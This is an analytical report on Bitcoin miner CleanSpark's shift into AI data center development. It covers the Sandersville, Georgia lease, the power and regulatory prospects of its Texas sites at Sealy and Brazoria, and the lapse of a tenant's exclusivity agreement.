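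Whether CleanSpark has what tenants want depends on its individual sites. It reported 1,809 MW of contracted power at the end of March 2026. The table combines that total with the state figures in The Bitcoin Pulse and the sizes CleanSpark has given for particular sites. It assumes that Sandersville and Washington each count as one of the 15 Georgia sites, and that operating capacity didn't change between the annual report and March.

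| Location | Sites | Contracted power | Average per site | Is power available now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sandersville, Georgia | 1 | about 250 MW | 250 MW | Yes |
| Washington, Georgia | 1 | 86 MW | 86 MW | Yes |
| Rest of Georgia | 13 | about 284 MW | 22 MW | Yes |
| Tennessee | 11 | 234 MW | 21 MW | Yes |
| Mississippi | 5 | 63 MW | 13 MW | Yes |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | 2 | 110 MW | 55 MW | Yes |
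| Sealy, Texas | 1 | 285 MW | 285 MW | No |
| Brazoria County, Texas | 1 | 300 MW | 300 MW | No |
| Remainder | – | about 197 MW | – | Unclear |
| Total | – | 1,809 MW | – | 1,027 MW live |

The remainder is CleanSpark's total minus the capacity of the sites with known figures. Some of it may be at the properties CleanSpark bought in South Dakota in December 2025 and Tennessee in February 2026, where it plans to build. Brazoria could grow by another 300 MW. The 1.8 GW total seems to exclude this expansion, since CleanSpark expects the Texas approval process to raise its total above 2.1 GW. CleanSpark calls Texas its largest power position, which matches these figures only if the Texas figure includes the expansion.

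A little over half of the contracted power is live. The two Texas sites still need final approval from ERCOT, and CFi.CN's *CleanSpark获66亿AI租赁 比特币挖矿后转型亮点* (2026) reports that CleanSpark expects power there in stages from mid-2027 to 2028.

CleanSpark used 70% of its 1,027 MW of live capacity in January–March 2026. Its sites consumed 1.56 million MWh, an average of 720 MW. Over 100,000 of its machines were out of service at the end of the quarter, mostly because they were awaiting installation, relocation or repair.

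CleanSpark says the prices in its power contracts in Georgia, Tennessee, Mississippi and Wyoming can change from hour to hour. These pricing terms don't show whether a supplier may cut the power. The available figures therefore can't be used to divide the 1,027 MW into firm and interruptible power, and any estimate of how much suits AI has to rely mainly on size.

Sandersville clearly qualifies because it has a tenant, and Sudock said its live power was critical to the deal. Sealy and Brazoria are large enough if ERCOT approves them. Together the three have about 835 MW, or 46% of the total.

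CleanSpark has several other possible AI sites. On the August call, one analyst counted 340 MW of potential AI capacity outside Sandersville, spread across Wyoming, Georgia and Tennessee. Another named the candidates as metropolitan Atlanta; Washington, Georgia; Jackson, Tennessee; and Cheyenne. Schultz said Washington was drawing the most interest, mainly because it could expand quickly, so its appeal depends partly on the 500 MW that engineers are still studying. Schultz considers Atlanta the East Coast's biggest AI data center market after Northern Virginia, and a smaller site there could suit a tenant that wants to be near other facilities.

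Adding the 340 MW brings the total to about 1,175 MW, or 65% of CleanSpark's contracted power. Only about 590 MW of that is live. The 1,175 MW total is a generous estimate because it assumes that Texas approves both sites, that the contracts at the other sites are firm or can be made firm, and that tenants will take sites of 60–110 MW.

Another 440 MW or so of live power is spread over small sites, many of them around 20 MW. Equipping each one for AI would be expensive relative to its capacity, so most will probably keep mining as long as mining covers their power bills.

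## The October 2025 decision to enter AI data centers

CleanSpark announced its move into AI data centers on October 20, 2025, just after a fiscal year of record revenue. Ten weeks earlier, it had changed its chief executive and told investors that its priorities would stay the same.

### A new chief executive with the same priorities

Matt Schultz replaced Zach Bradford as chief executive on August 10, 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *CleanSpark Chair Matt Schultz Returns as CEO* (2025). Bradford also left the board, which shrank from six members to five. The two men had founded the company in 2014. Schultz ran it until Bradford took over in October 2019, then became executive chairman.

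When CleanSpark (2025) announced the change, Bradford said he wanted to focus on his family. Schultz said the board thought it was the right time for new leadership "as we look to fully capture opportunities available to CleanSpark." Neither mentioned AI or a disagreement over strategy.

Apart from what followed, there is only weak evidence that the board removed Bradford because it wanted to enter AI. As executive chairman, Schultz shared responsibility for the Bitcoin-only strategy. He kept the rest of the management team and repeated the priorities the company had set out a week earlier under Bradford. One of these was further "data center development", which could have meant AI, but CleanSpark also called its mines data centers.

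In early September, Schultz still emphasized day-to-day operations and the growth of the company's bitcoin holdings (CleanSpark (2025)). He hinted at something new when he reshuffled his managers, telling investors that CleanSpark would make money from its power "through Bitcoin mining and beyond."

### Why customers' demand mattered

Some miners that had moved into AI before CleanSpark now had valuable contracts. CoreWeave agreed in July to buy Core Scientific, the miner that hosted its computers, for $9 billion. Cipher had also announced an AI deal for a Texas property it had bought about a year earlier, as a JPMorgan analyst pointed out on CleanSpark's November 25 call with investors (AllMind's *CLSK Q4 2025 Earnings Call*).

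On that call, Schultz said that when Core Scientific signed its first big AI contract, miners expected to convert their sites and then find customers. Now, he said, customers were approaching miners before the sites were converted. Harry Sudock added that companies that had hesitated 12 to 18 months earlier were now in more of a hurry as power grew scarcer.

Another analyst asked why, if demand was so strong, some miners had been promising AI leases for a year without signing any. Schultz blamed building design. Chip makers publish reference architectures, detailed plans for the power, cooling and cabling that a particular group of chips needs, so a finished building may not suit the next tenant. Like Cipher's Tyler Page, he preferred to wait for a lease before building. This reduced the risk of an empty building, but CleanSpark could not collect AI rent until long after a tenant signed.

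Trouble in mining was probably a smaller factor in the decision. In July–September 2025, CleanSpark's mining margin still covered depreciation, and the worst of the fall in bitcoin's price came after the announcement. Gary Vecchiarelli, the chief financial officer, did argue, with good reason as it turned out, that steady AI income would help the company through the "peaks and valleys" of mining.

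### Choosing between AI and Bitcoin at each site

Before the announcement, CleanSpark had begun reviewing every site to see whether AI would be a better use of its power. Size, fiber connections and distance from a city were important because different kinds of AI work need different sites. Campuses of about 1 GW or more mostly suit training, the process of creating a model. Those of 200–800 MW can combine training with inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. Small sites near cities suit inference that needs low latency, a very short delay between request and answer.

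Sandersville, CleanSpark's largest live site, ranked first, and Sudock said the supplier couldn't force it to shut down. The sites around Atlanta ranked second, followed by what Schultz called "a whole bunch of third-place sites," including some in Tennessee. Schultz planned to move mining from the most promising AI locations to remote areas where utilities offer miners better rates for interruptible power.

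The Georgia utility executive who valued miners' flexibility had asked CleanSpark to combine AI and mining at the same site. Schultz expected many sites to do both.

The review led CleanSpark to slow the installation of 19,000 new Bitmain mining machines, with a combined hashrate of about 6 EH/s, because an AI tenant might want the power they would use. The delay caused most of the company's shortfall against the hashrate it had forecast for the end of 2025.

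At 13.5 J/TH, the new machines would draw about 81 MW. At November 2025's average hashprice and a power cost of $56 per MWh, they would have earned about $12 million a quarter after electricity. Giving up that income to keep good AI sites available seems reasonable, provided tenants eventually want them.

### What CleanSpark announced on October 20

CleanSpark (2025) focused the announcement on its new senior vice president of AI data centers, Jeffrey Thomas. He had been president of AI data centers at Humain, a Saudi AI company, where he led the kingdom's multibillion-dollar data center program. CleanSpark needed someone with this background because its own experience was in building Bitcoin mines. In February 2026, it still listed "limited experience" in AI among its risks (CleanSpark (2026)).

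The company called Georgia a strategic region for AI, for converting existing sites and adding new ones. It had recently contracted for more power and property in College Park, a city beside Atlanta's main airport, but it didn't disclose how much. It also said it was evaluating much larger campuses elsewhere.

CleanSpark named no tenant and gave no budget or opening date. Its business model was also unclear, because its plan to develop and operate AI infrastructure and "deliver high-value compute" could have meant either renting out buildings or buying GPUs and selling computing time. The shares still rose as much as 13% on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *CleanSpark Shares Surge After Bitcoin Miner Joins Pivot to AI* (2025).

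Five weeks later, on the November call, Schultz said CleanSpark would look for long-term tenants rather than buy GPUs, at least at first. He put the cost of an AI building at close to $10 million per MW, compared with about $1 million for a mine. The company had just raised $1.15 billion by selling convertible notes. Its first two targets were now Sandersville and a newly bought site in Sealy, Texas, rather than College Park, the only specific site in the October announcement.

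### College Park still has no announced AI tenant

Schultz told investors in November 2025 that CleanSpark had over 100 MW around Atlanta, including College Park and Norcross, and that only Sandersville was attracting more urgent interest. CleanSpark added another 25 MW in the Atlanta area in spring 2026. But by late November 2026 it had announced only one AI lease, at Sandersville.

The Atlanta sites' closeness to users, their main selling point, may be less valuable than Schultz implied. A chatbot can take several seconds to write an answer, so saving a few milliseconds by being nearby often makes little difference. Customers that need low latency or want to be near other facilities could still fill College Park, but they are a narrower group than AI companies in general. The 100 MW is also split between the Atlanta sites, so none of them can offer a hyperscaler anything close to Sandersville's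 capacity.

### Submer and the factory-built modules

On October 28, CleanSpark (2025) named Submer as its first partner for AI data centers. Submer, based in Barcelona, makes liquid-cooling systems and prefabricated data center equipment. Thomas knew Submer's chief executive from his time at Humain, and CleanSpark already used Submer's equipment in its Bitcoin mines.

Under the plan, CleanSpark would build a powered shell, and Submer would make the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems in a factory and deliver them as modules. Work on the shell and the modules could then proceed at the same time, without crowding electricians, plumbers and other trades into an unfinished building.

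Schultz said early estimates put the saving at 10–15% compared with doing the work on site. If that applied to the full $10 million per MW, CleanSpark would save about $175–260 million on a building with Sandersville's 175 MW of critical IT load. The estimate was closer to a sales projection than a measured result, because the two companies hadn't yet built one of these AI facilities in the United States and Submer was still setting up its Houston factory.

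The agreement was also non-binding. Thomas expected definitive agreements "in the coming weeks," and Schultz said the company did not usually announce preliminary deals but had made an exception. More than three months later, in its February 2026 results, CleanSpark still listed failure to complete a definitive agreement with Submer as a risk.

It's unclear whether Submer will supply any of the equipment for Sandersville. By August 2026, CleanSpark had ordered and paid for all the site's equipment with long delivery times (CleanSpark, 2026), so it had presumably chosen its main suppliers. It could use factory-built modules from another company, such as the one in Houston that Schultz named on the November call.

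### The 2026–2028 roadmap

The table compares the plans and dates Schultz and Sudock gave on the November 2025 call with CleanSpark's position a year later. Its sources are the call, a lease summary by CleanSpark's law firm, Davis Polk (*CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement*), and CFi.CN for the Texas dates.

| Part of the plan | November 2025 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
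| First AI lease | Well within a year | Signed in July 2026 |
| Critical IT load at Sandersville | About 200 MW | 175 MW |
| First space for a tenant at Sandersville | No firm date | October–December 2027 |
| First power at Sealy | 207 MW in the first half of 2027 | Mid-2027 |
| Remaining power at Sealy | 40 MW in 2028 and 40 MW in 2029 | In stages to 2028 |
| Tenant for Sealy | In early discussions | None; exclusive talks had lapsed |

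CleanSpark delivered the most important item, its first lease, in about eight months. That was slower than some of Schultz's comments had suggested, but well within the year he had promised. In November he said that two possible tenants wanted to sign by the end of 2025, though he admitted it was hard to say whether they would. Cipher took longer to go from buying its Texas property to announcing a deal.

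Vecchiarelli had said that CleanSpark's first priority was a tenant with high credit quality, which would help the company borrow on good terms. Davis Polk describes the tenant it found as a leading global technology company with a high investment-grade credit rating. The lease is directly with that company, not with a neocloud.

The record is weaker on delivery. Schultz said in November 2025 that customers were asking for space in 2026, and he presented fast construction as one of CleanSpark's main advantages. The first space at Sandersville is now due about two years after the October announcement. Much of that delay follows from his decision to wait for a lease before building. That decision was probably sensible, but the delay makes it hard to support the claim that CleanSpark builds unusually fast.

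Thomas's contribution is hard to separate from the value of the Sandersville site. By November 2025 his team was vetting tenants and planning how to develop and run the campuses. CleanSpark signed its first lease nine months after announcing his appointment, a good result for a new business. But Sandersville already had the power, and Sudock said the company had been receiving unsolicited inquiries about it. Schultz also gave Thomas part of the credit for the site review, although the company was already describing that review on the day it announced his hiring. A lease at a site with less obvious appeal would be better evidence of his contribution.

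### From "America's Bitcoin Miner" to "data center developer"

CleanSpark began calling itself a data center developer before it had an AI tenant. In August 2025 it still described itself as "America's Bitcoin Miner" and a "pure play Bitcoin miner" with a portfolio of mining facilities. In its October 20 announcement, it kept the slogan but called itself "a market-leading data center developer" with a portfolio of "power, land, and data centers." The new description was accurate only if Bitcoin mines counted as data centers.

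The company also began to describe its power more generously. In late October it said it owned and operated more than 1 GW. By February 2026 it said it "controlled" more than 1.8 GW, a looser term that could include contracted power that wasn't yet live. Submer credited CleanSpark with 3 GW of land and power "under development", which appears to combine its existing 1 GW with a pipeline of more than 2 GW of possible projects.

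CleanSpark had dropped the slogan from its description of itself by the February results. Vecchiarelli said then that CleanSpark was "no longer a single-track business," but its income statement had only one line of revenue, Bitcoin mining. The company also gained $11.8 million that quarter on derivatives, but it used them mainly to earn money from its bitcoin, so they did little to reduce its dependence on Bitcoin.

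By September 2026, CleanSpark had renamed its monthly "Bitcoin Mining Update" an "Operational Update" (CleanSpark, 2026). On November 24, it again called itself a data center developer when it reported a year in which all its revenue had come from mining (CleanSpark, 2026). It still had about 200,000 mining machines, according to CFi.CN, and its one AI lease covered a site with about 14% of its contracted power.

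By then, the new name was more reasonable than in October 2025, because CleanSpark had a signed lease and a data center under construction. But it still gave a poor idea of where the company's income came from.

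## Sealy and Brazoria: buying Texas power for AI tenants

CleanSpark's two Texas sites fit the name "data center developer" better than its mines do, because it bought both for AI and neither had a mine on it. They also account for 585 MW of the roughly 780 MW that CleanSpark has contracted but can't yet use.

### Two sites near Houston

In the weeks after it announced its move into AI in October 2025, CleanSpark acquired 271 acres with 285 MW of planned grid power in Sealy, a small city about 50 miles west of Houston. The second site is 447 acres in Brazoria County, on the coast south of Houston. In February 2026 CleanSpark expected to complete that purchase by the end of March (MarketBeat, 2026), and Parameter (2026) reports that it closed the deal the same month.

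Neither site could supply a tenant with power when CleanSpark bought it. Sealy needed a substation, which was under construction by May 2026, according to Barchart's *CleanSpark Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*. Brazoria was further from having power. It had equipment to connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines for an initial 300 MW, but CleanSpark expected the first power there only between October 2027 and March 2028.

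ERCOT, which operates the Texas grid, approves large connections but doesn't sell electricity. In most of the state, one regulated company owns the local wires and competing retailers sell power over them, so an ERCOT approval doesn't determine what a tenant will pay per MWh.

CleanSpark doesn't give a price for either site in its results releases, but its balance sheets give a rough upper limit on its spending by the end of March 2026. Over the previous six months, it added about $200 million to its property and equipment before depreciation, and another $40 million to its other long-term assets. Those sums include mining machines and new land at Sandersville. Even if all $240 million had gone to Texas, the cost would be about $410,000 per MW across the 585 MW. CleanSpark may owe more as the sites progress, but buying land and grid access clearly costs far less than the data center itself,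 which it expects to cost $10–12 million per MW of critical IT load at Sandersville.

### How an empty site differs from a mine

A miner that converts a site starts with a working grid connection and a mining business that pays for the power until the tenant arrives. CleanSpark had neither in Texas, where it was buying a position in an approval process and betting that it could find a tenant before the power arrived or soon after.

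Because Sealy and Brazoria are empty sites, CleanSpark has no machines to move and loses no mining income when construction starts. It could also choose the land for its size, whereas most of its mines came from other miners and are too small for a hyperscaler. Sealy has about an acre per MW and Brazoria three-quarters of an acre, compared with about half an acre at the new Sandersville parcel.

The buildings matter less than power in this comparison. Even at Sandersville, CleanSpark is building the data center on a vacant 122-acre parcel down the road from its mine. The mine's main contribution to the lease was live power, which the Texas sites lack. A site that already draws power has also passed the grid operator's studies. Sites still waiting for power are exposed to state rule changes, and Texas has made substantial ones in the meantime.

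### Reconciling 585 MW, 885 MW and 2.1 GW

CleanSpark's published figures for its Texas power differ mainly in how they count the second 300 MW at Brazoria. In its May 2026 results, the company reported 585 MW of "ERCOT-approved capacity," made up of 285 MW at Sealy and the first 300 MW at Brazoria, which ERCOT approved in early 2026. The second 300 MW was still under review.

| Site | Land | Approved by ERCOT | Under review | Total |
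| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sealy | 271 acres | 285 MW | – | 285 MW |
| Brazoria | 447 acres | 300 MW | 300 MW | 600 MW |
| Both | 718 acres | 585 MW | 300 MW | 885 MW |

The 885 MW that CleanSpark calls "secured and planned" therefore includes 300 MW that it hasn't secured. In February, CleanSpark (2026) gave the figure as "up to 890 megawatts" of potential capacity, which looks like the same total rounded up. The release's headline overstated this by saying that the company "secures" the 890 MW.

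The company-wide figures fit the same explanation. Adding the second 300 MW at Brazoria to the 1,809 MW under contract at the end of March gives 2,109 MW, which matches CleanSpark's forecast that ERCOT's review would take it past 2.1 GW. The company could reach that total without a new site, but only if ERCOT approves the whole expansion.

ERCOT's approval of the 585 MW was an important step, but the projects still had to complete the work and checks required before a site can draw power.

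These are all gross figures. If the Texas sites delivered the same share of their power to computers as Sandersville, 885 MW would support about 620 MW of critical IT load. At Sandersville's cost per MW, the buildings would cost roughly $6–7.5 billion. Signing a tenant for all the Texas capacity would commit CleanSpark to a project about three and a half times the size of Sandersville, its first, which it hadn't yet built.

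### The letter of intent of July 2026

The Sandersville tenant also signed a letter of intent and an exclusivity agreement covering all 718 acres and up to 885 MW in Texas, according to The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Signs $6.6B Data Center Lease, Puts Texas Portfolio Under Exclusivity*. A letter of intent outlines a proposed deal, usually without binding either party to complete it. Under the exclusivity agreement, CleanSpark agreed to negotiate only with this tenant for a limited time.

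That arrangement favored the tenant, which could study the sites and wait for news from ERCOT without worrying that a competitor would take them. CleanSpark gave up the chance to make bidders compete. In return, it got encouraging news for investors and a serious negotiation with a company whose credit and technical requirements it already knew.

On the August 6 investor call (CleanSpark, 2026), Schultz repeated a warning from July that the company was in an exclusivity window, "not at the finish line." But he also said the agreement showed how the tenant viewed the rest of CleanSpark's portfolio. He argued that buyers of computing capacity want room to grow by gigawatts with a developer they trust.

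The agreement was a reasonable sign of interest, since the tenant had just leased 175 MW of critical IT load for 20 years and presumably had some use for more. But the letter covered the largest possible version of the Texas portfolio, including power that ERCOT hadn't approved, and the 885 MW figure measured what CleanSpark could offer rather than how much the tenant wanted.

### What Texas requires of a large power user

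CleanSpark bought both sites after Texas tightened its rules for large power users. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, set requirements for new users of at least 75 MW. It was meant partly to weed out speculative projects and to keep other customers from paying for grid equipment that a failed project leaves behind. The law left many details to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's utilities and oversees ERCOT.

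Each half of Brazoria is four times the threshold. The table sets out the law's main requirements and what they mean there.

| Requirement | Effect at Brazoria |
| --- | --- |
| Pay at least $100,000 for the initial study | Negligible beside the cost of a data center |
| Prove control of the land | Straightforward, since CleanSpark completed the purchase |
| Disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas | CleanSpark must report any request whose approval would lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one |
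| Provide a financial commitment based on the project's size | $15 million for 300 MW at $50,000 per MW, the rate in a draft of the commission's rule |
| Disclose backup generators | In a grid emergency, ERCOT may order a site with substantial backup to use it or cut demand |
| Install equipment that lets the utility cut the site's power during forced outages | Applies to large users that connect after 2025, so it covers both halves |

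The first four requirements are a much bigger obstacle to a speculator with an option on a field than to CleanSpark. Even the $15 million is under 1% of the cost of building a 300 MW data center.

The last two matter more to a tenant. Harry Sudock had said that the power supplier at Sandersville couldn't force the site to shut down. CleanSpark can't offer that at Brazoria, because the site must be able to take part if ERCOT orders outages to keep the grid from collapsing. Such outages are rare, and the best-known case is the winter storm of February 2021. An AI data center would normally have backup generators, but its designers would have to plan for interruptions longer than a brief local fault.

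Senate Bill 6 was over a year old when the tenant signed the letter, so the tenant would have known about all of this. The law may have made Texas less attractive than Georgia, but it can't by itself explain why interest would fade after July 2026.

### From individual studies to Batch Zero

ERCOT was also changing how it studied large projects. Engineers would model many projects together, rather than one request at a time, to work out how much power the grid could deliver to all of them. ERCOT calls the first of these batch studies Batch Zero.

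Studying projects in a batch gives engineers a more realistic picture, because they don't assume that each project is the only new one. The drawback for developers is that projects in the same area compete for the same spare capacity. If nearby projects also need power, ERCOT might find that Brazoria could have its second 300 MW only in stages, or only after someone builds a new line.

The volume of requests made this more likely. By August 2026 they totaled about 474 GW, more than double the November 2025 figure and more than five times the grid's record demand, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) puts data centers' share of the total at about 90%.

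The new rules seemed to be removing some weaker projects. Developers had to attest by a deadline that they met the requirements of Senate Bill 6, and Gary Vecchiarelli said on the August call that several owners had offered CleanSpark sites just before that date. He took this to mean that the company could buy cheaply from struggling developers, as it had with mines in Georgia. He could well be right, but more cheap sites in Texas would also give tenants more alternatives to CleanSpark.

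### The August 2026 audit

On August 3, less than three weeks after CleanSpark announced the letter of intent, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the utility commission and ERCOT to audit every data center going through the connection process. He told them to finish the audits before letting projects move forward and to deny a connection to any data center that failed to comply. He wrote that he ordered the audits because some data centers had not complied with a state survey of their water and power use (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). CleanSpark had no data center operating in Texas, so it was probably not among them.

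The audit added to a growing political dispute over who should bear the costs of data centers. Texas Scorecard's *Abbott Directs Regulators To Make Data Centers Pay Their Own Infrastructure Costs* reports that Abbott told the same agencies in June to make sure residents didn't pay for grid upgrades that data centers needed. That instruction could raise the cost of connecting a site like Brazoria, and the audit put the site's schedule at risk.

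Much of the audit shouldn't trouble CleanSpark, because it checks compliance with existing requirements and collects information on a project's owners and its effects on the community. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) says the audit isn't a moratorium on data centers. But the governor set no deadline for finishing it, and on August 10 ERCOT asked for exceptions to some of its own Batch Zero deadlines. A developer could meet every requirement and still be unable to tell a tenant when the review would end.

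It was also unclear how much the audit affected the 585 MW that ERCOT had already approved. The governor's letter required an audit "before any additional data centers are approved to move forward," which suggests that approved projects might continue. His press release, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), more broadly required it before "any data center project moves forward." Only the second half of Brazoria had to wait under the narrower reading, while both sites had to wait under the broader one because neither had finished connecting.

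On August 6, Schultz acknowledged that some people might see a short-term setback but said that CleanSpark didn't, and he praised the governor's "thoughtful attention" to the market. ERCOT had told applicants that its final Batch Zero determinations would be late, and the next milestone was a commission meeting on August 20. Even so, Schultz said the exclusivity agreement "remains intact" and that CleanSpark expected no change to the dates for power at either site.

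This was too optimistic about the tenant. The exclusivity period had expired by the time CleanSpark reported its annual results on November 24, and the company attributed the expiry to a changed regulatory environment, according to CFi.CN.

### Why the exclusivity may have lapsed

The regulatory change was most likely the audit, since Senate Bill 6 and the June instruction on costs both came before the letter of intent. If the tenant couldn't learn how much power it would get, or when, it had good reason not to sign a lease. The period could then have run out without a falling-out between the companies. The tenant stayed in the talks, which supports this explanation.

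However, CleanSpark also reported in November that the power facilities at both sites were on schedule. If regulation hadn't delayed the power, why it would have stopped the deal is less clear. The tenant may have wanted the whole 885 MW, in which case the first 585 MW could have been on schedule while the other 300 MW remained in doubt. This fits Schultz's description of buyers who want to grow by gigawatts. Or the tenant may have been less confident than CleanSpark that the schedule would hold.

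Regulation alone also doesn't explain why the two companies didn't extend the period, which would have been easy if both had wanted to. Their letting it expire suggests that at least one of them saw little benefit in continuing on the same terms.

The tenant may have found power elsewhere or reduced its plans, or the two sides may have disagreed about rent. CleanSpark would have had a reason to mention only regulation, because investors are likely to be more forgiving of a delay caused by the state than of a customer's doubts. But there is no direct evidence for any of these explanations, and a tenant that had ruled out Texas would have had little reason to keep talking.

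It is also possible that CleanSpark wanted to be free to negotiate with other customers. The audit and the new rules may eliminate many competing projects, which would make approved power more valuable, and the company is now talking to several possible customers. But if it had ended exclusivity to get a better price, it would probably have presented this as its own choice rather than blaming the regulatory environment.

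Most likely, the audit made the tenant unwilling to commit on the original timetable, and CleanSpark then saw no point in turning away other customers. The expiry of exclusivity is still a setback. Schultz had cited exclusivity as evidence of how highly the tenant valued the Texas sites, so losing it should lower that estimate somewhat, but not to zero, because the tenant had never promised to lease them.

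### When a tenant could move in

In late November 2026, CleanSpark expected power to arrive at the two sites in stages from mid-2027 to 2028, starting with about 200 MW at Sealy. A year earlier, it had expected the last 40 MW at Sealy in 2029, so either it has brought that stage forward or the new range leaves it out.

The lack of a tenant is now likely a bigger constraint at Sealy than the grid. At Sandersville, CleanSpark expects to deliver the first space about 15–17 months after announcing the lease. Site preparation there was already under way when it signed the lease. If CleanSpark signed a tenant for Sealy in January 2027 and built at the same pace, the first space would be ready around April to June 2028, close to a year after the first power arrives. CleanSpark could shorten the gap by starting construction without a lease, but Schultz prefers to sign a tenant first.

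Each year of delay could postpone about $270 million in net operating income before interest, if the first 207 MW at Sealy earned as much per MW of gross capacity as Sandersville is expected to. CleanSpark could still earn that income later by signing a full-length lease, and it wouldn't have to borrow for the building in the meantime. But it would have a large, finished grid connection and no rent to cover its cost.

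CleanSpark would usually install mining machines while it waits. But at the hashprice of early December, its fleet would earn less per MWh than the company was paying for power a year earlier. Unless bitcoin recovers or CleanSpark gets unusually cheap power in Texas, mining at Sealy would do little to cover the cost of waiting.

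## Sandersville, Georgia: from Bitcoin mine to $6.6 billion lease

Sandersville has live power and a signed tenant, both of which CleanSpark's Texas sites lack. It is a city of fewer than 6,000 people in Washington County, between Macon and Augusta. (CleanSpark's mine in Washington, Georgia, is in a different county.) CleanSpark bought a Bitcoin mine there in 2022, roughly tripled its power, and in 2026 leased all of that power to a technology company.

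### A mine for $33 million

In September 2022 the miner Mawson Infrastructure Group agreed to sell the site for up to $33 million so that it could concentrate on Pennsylvania and Texas. Matt Schultz later said these were "challenging political and economic times" for the seller. CleanSpark also bought 6,468 machines that were already running there. CleanSpark (2022) gave this breakdown of the price:

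| Part of the price | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Cash at closing | $17 million |
| Shares at closing | $6.5 million |
| Further shares, if certain commitments were met | $4.5 million |
| Notes owed to Mawson | $3 million |
| Further payment, if certain conditions were met | $2 million |
| **Site** | **$33 million** |
| Mining machines, in cash | $9.5 million |
| **Total** | **$42.5 million** |

The mine was using 80 MW, so CleanSpark paid at most about $410,000 per MW in use. It also took over an expansion meant to add 150 MW by late 2023. The expansion turned out to be the valuable part, because 80 MW would have been far too small for the tenant that signed in 2026.

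The mining machines have become outdated much faster than the grid connection. In 2022 CleanSpark expected a 230 MW site to run about 7 EH/s, which implies an efficiency of around 33 J/TH. At the efficiency of its fleet in late 2025, a slightly larger 250 MW would run more than twice as much, about 15.6 EH/s.

### From 80 to 250 MW

The city very likely supplies the power. Sandersville runs its own electric utility and belongs to MEAG Power, a group of Georgia cities that jointly own power plants. When he sold the mine, Mawson's chief executive thanked the city for being a "high-quality" partner. MEAG also supplies Washington, Georgia, where MEAG asked CleanSpark to submit the study for up to 500 MW more.

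Harry Sudock has said the power supplier can't force the site to shut down. The price of power in CleanSpark's Georgia contracts can change from hour to hour, and the tenant would bear that risk under the new lease because it pays the running costs.

A 20-year lease also needs 20 years of power. Lenders would normally examine the power supply closely before financing the building, so their willingness to fund it is some reassurance.

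According to AllInvestView, the site was fully operating at 250 MW by May 2026, 20 MW more than the 2022 plan. Most of the expansion was probably in place by October 2024. CleanSpark's sites in southeast Georgia had a combined 365 MW by then, which is likely more than the smaller sites there could account for on their own.

Schultz and TeraWulf's Nazar Khan have put the cost of building a mine at $500,000 to $1 million per MW. At that rate, the extra 170 MW would have cost $85–170 million. With the purchase price, the site would have cost roughly $120–200 million, not including machines. The data center will cost about ten times as much.

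### Why CleanSpark bought another 122 acres

In early 2026, CleanSpark bought a vacant 122-acre parcel a short way down the road from the mine instead of tearing it down and building on the same land. Sudock said on the August 2026 investor call that this was important because the company could build the data center without existing structures in the way.

The mine can also keep running until the data center needs its power. If it ran at full capacity for the 15 months from the lease announcement to October 2027, it would use about 2.7 million MWh. After power costs, it would earn $44–58 million at CleanSpark's estimated margin for July–September 2026, but nothing at the hashprice of early December.

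CleanSpark's existing mine at Sandersville saves it little on construction. When an analyst asked whether existing infrastructure had lowered the cost estimate, Sudock said the live substation was worth a "very modest" amount and that costs were otherwise the same as on any empty site. The substation mattered much more in winning the tenant.

CleanSpark bought the land and began preparing it before it had a lease, a limited exception to Schultz's preference for signing a tenant first. Land and earthworks cost little compared with the building, and starting on them early can save months once a tenant signs.

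### What the tenant signed

CleanSpark had given a number of large companies, including the eventual Sandersville tenant, access to an online archive of documents on several sites. Schultz said he was surprised that they asked for everything rather than picking one site. By May 2026 CleanSpark was negotiating with a lead tenant for Sandersville, and it announced the lease on July 14.

The main terms come from CleanSpark's August call, Davis Polk, and Quartr's *CleanSpark (CLSK) Investor update summary* (2026).

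| Term | Sandersville lease |
| --- | --- |
| Landlord | An affiliate of CleanSpark |
| Tenant | An unnamed global technology company with a high investment-grade credit rating |
| Length | 20 years, with two five-year extension options |
| Capacity | Nearly 250 MW gross, 175 MW of critical IT load |
| Contracted revenue | About $6.6 billion over 20 years |
| Revenue if both extensions go ahead | About $11.6 billion over 30 years |
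| Average NOI | About $330 million a year |
| Costs the tenant pays | Taxes, insurance, operating costs and major maintenance |
| Landlord's building cost | $10–12 million per MW of critical IT load |
| Delivery | First data hall in October–December 2027, full capacity in early 2028 |

A data hall is a room or large section of a building that houses the tenant's computers. Delivering the halls one at a time lets rent start before the whole project is finished.

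The lease covers the entire campus, so mining there will end. Schultz had expected many sites to combine mining with AI, but he told investors in August that CleanSpark would move out of Sandersville "in a couple of years" and reuse its mining equipment elsewhere.

CleanSpark benefits from the tenant being responsible for major maintenance. Some batteries, cooling units and generators will need replacing well before 2047. If CleanSpark had to pay for replacements, it would need to set aside part of the rent each year, and its true income would be lower than its NOI.

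CleanSpark has kept the tenant's name confidential, according to The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease with unnamed global tech* (2026), so investors can't check the tenant's credit rating themselves. Lenders presumably know who it is.

Schultz said the lease needed no "credit wrapper", a guarantee in which a stronger company promises to pay if the tenant doesn't. Such guarantees are useful when the tenant is a young neocloud. A large company with a strong credit rating doesn't need one, provided it signed the lease itself rather than through a thinly funded subsidiary. Davis Polk says the lease is directly with the technology company. When CleanSpark announced the deal, it didn't disclose whether the tenant would provide guarantees or pay any rent in advance, according to The Energy Mag.

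The tenant's investment in computing equipment should give CleanSpark more protection once the building is open. Khan said TeraWulf's customer was spending $30–40 million per MW on such equipment. At that rate, filling Sandersville would cost the tenant $5–7 billion. A company that had spent that much would be unlikely to abandon the building over a modest fall in market rents. CleanSpark is more exposed before delivery because the tenant may be entitled to lower rent or to end the lease if the project misses its milestones.

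### Why only 175 MW reaches the computers

In November 2025, CleanSpark expected about 200 MW of critical IT load at Sandersville, but the lease provides for 175 MW. If the same share of the site's power reached the computers as at TeraWulf's Kentucky site, Sandersville would have about 209 MW of critical IT load. At the same rent per MW, the extra 34 MW would add about $64 million a year in rent.

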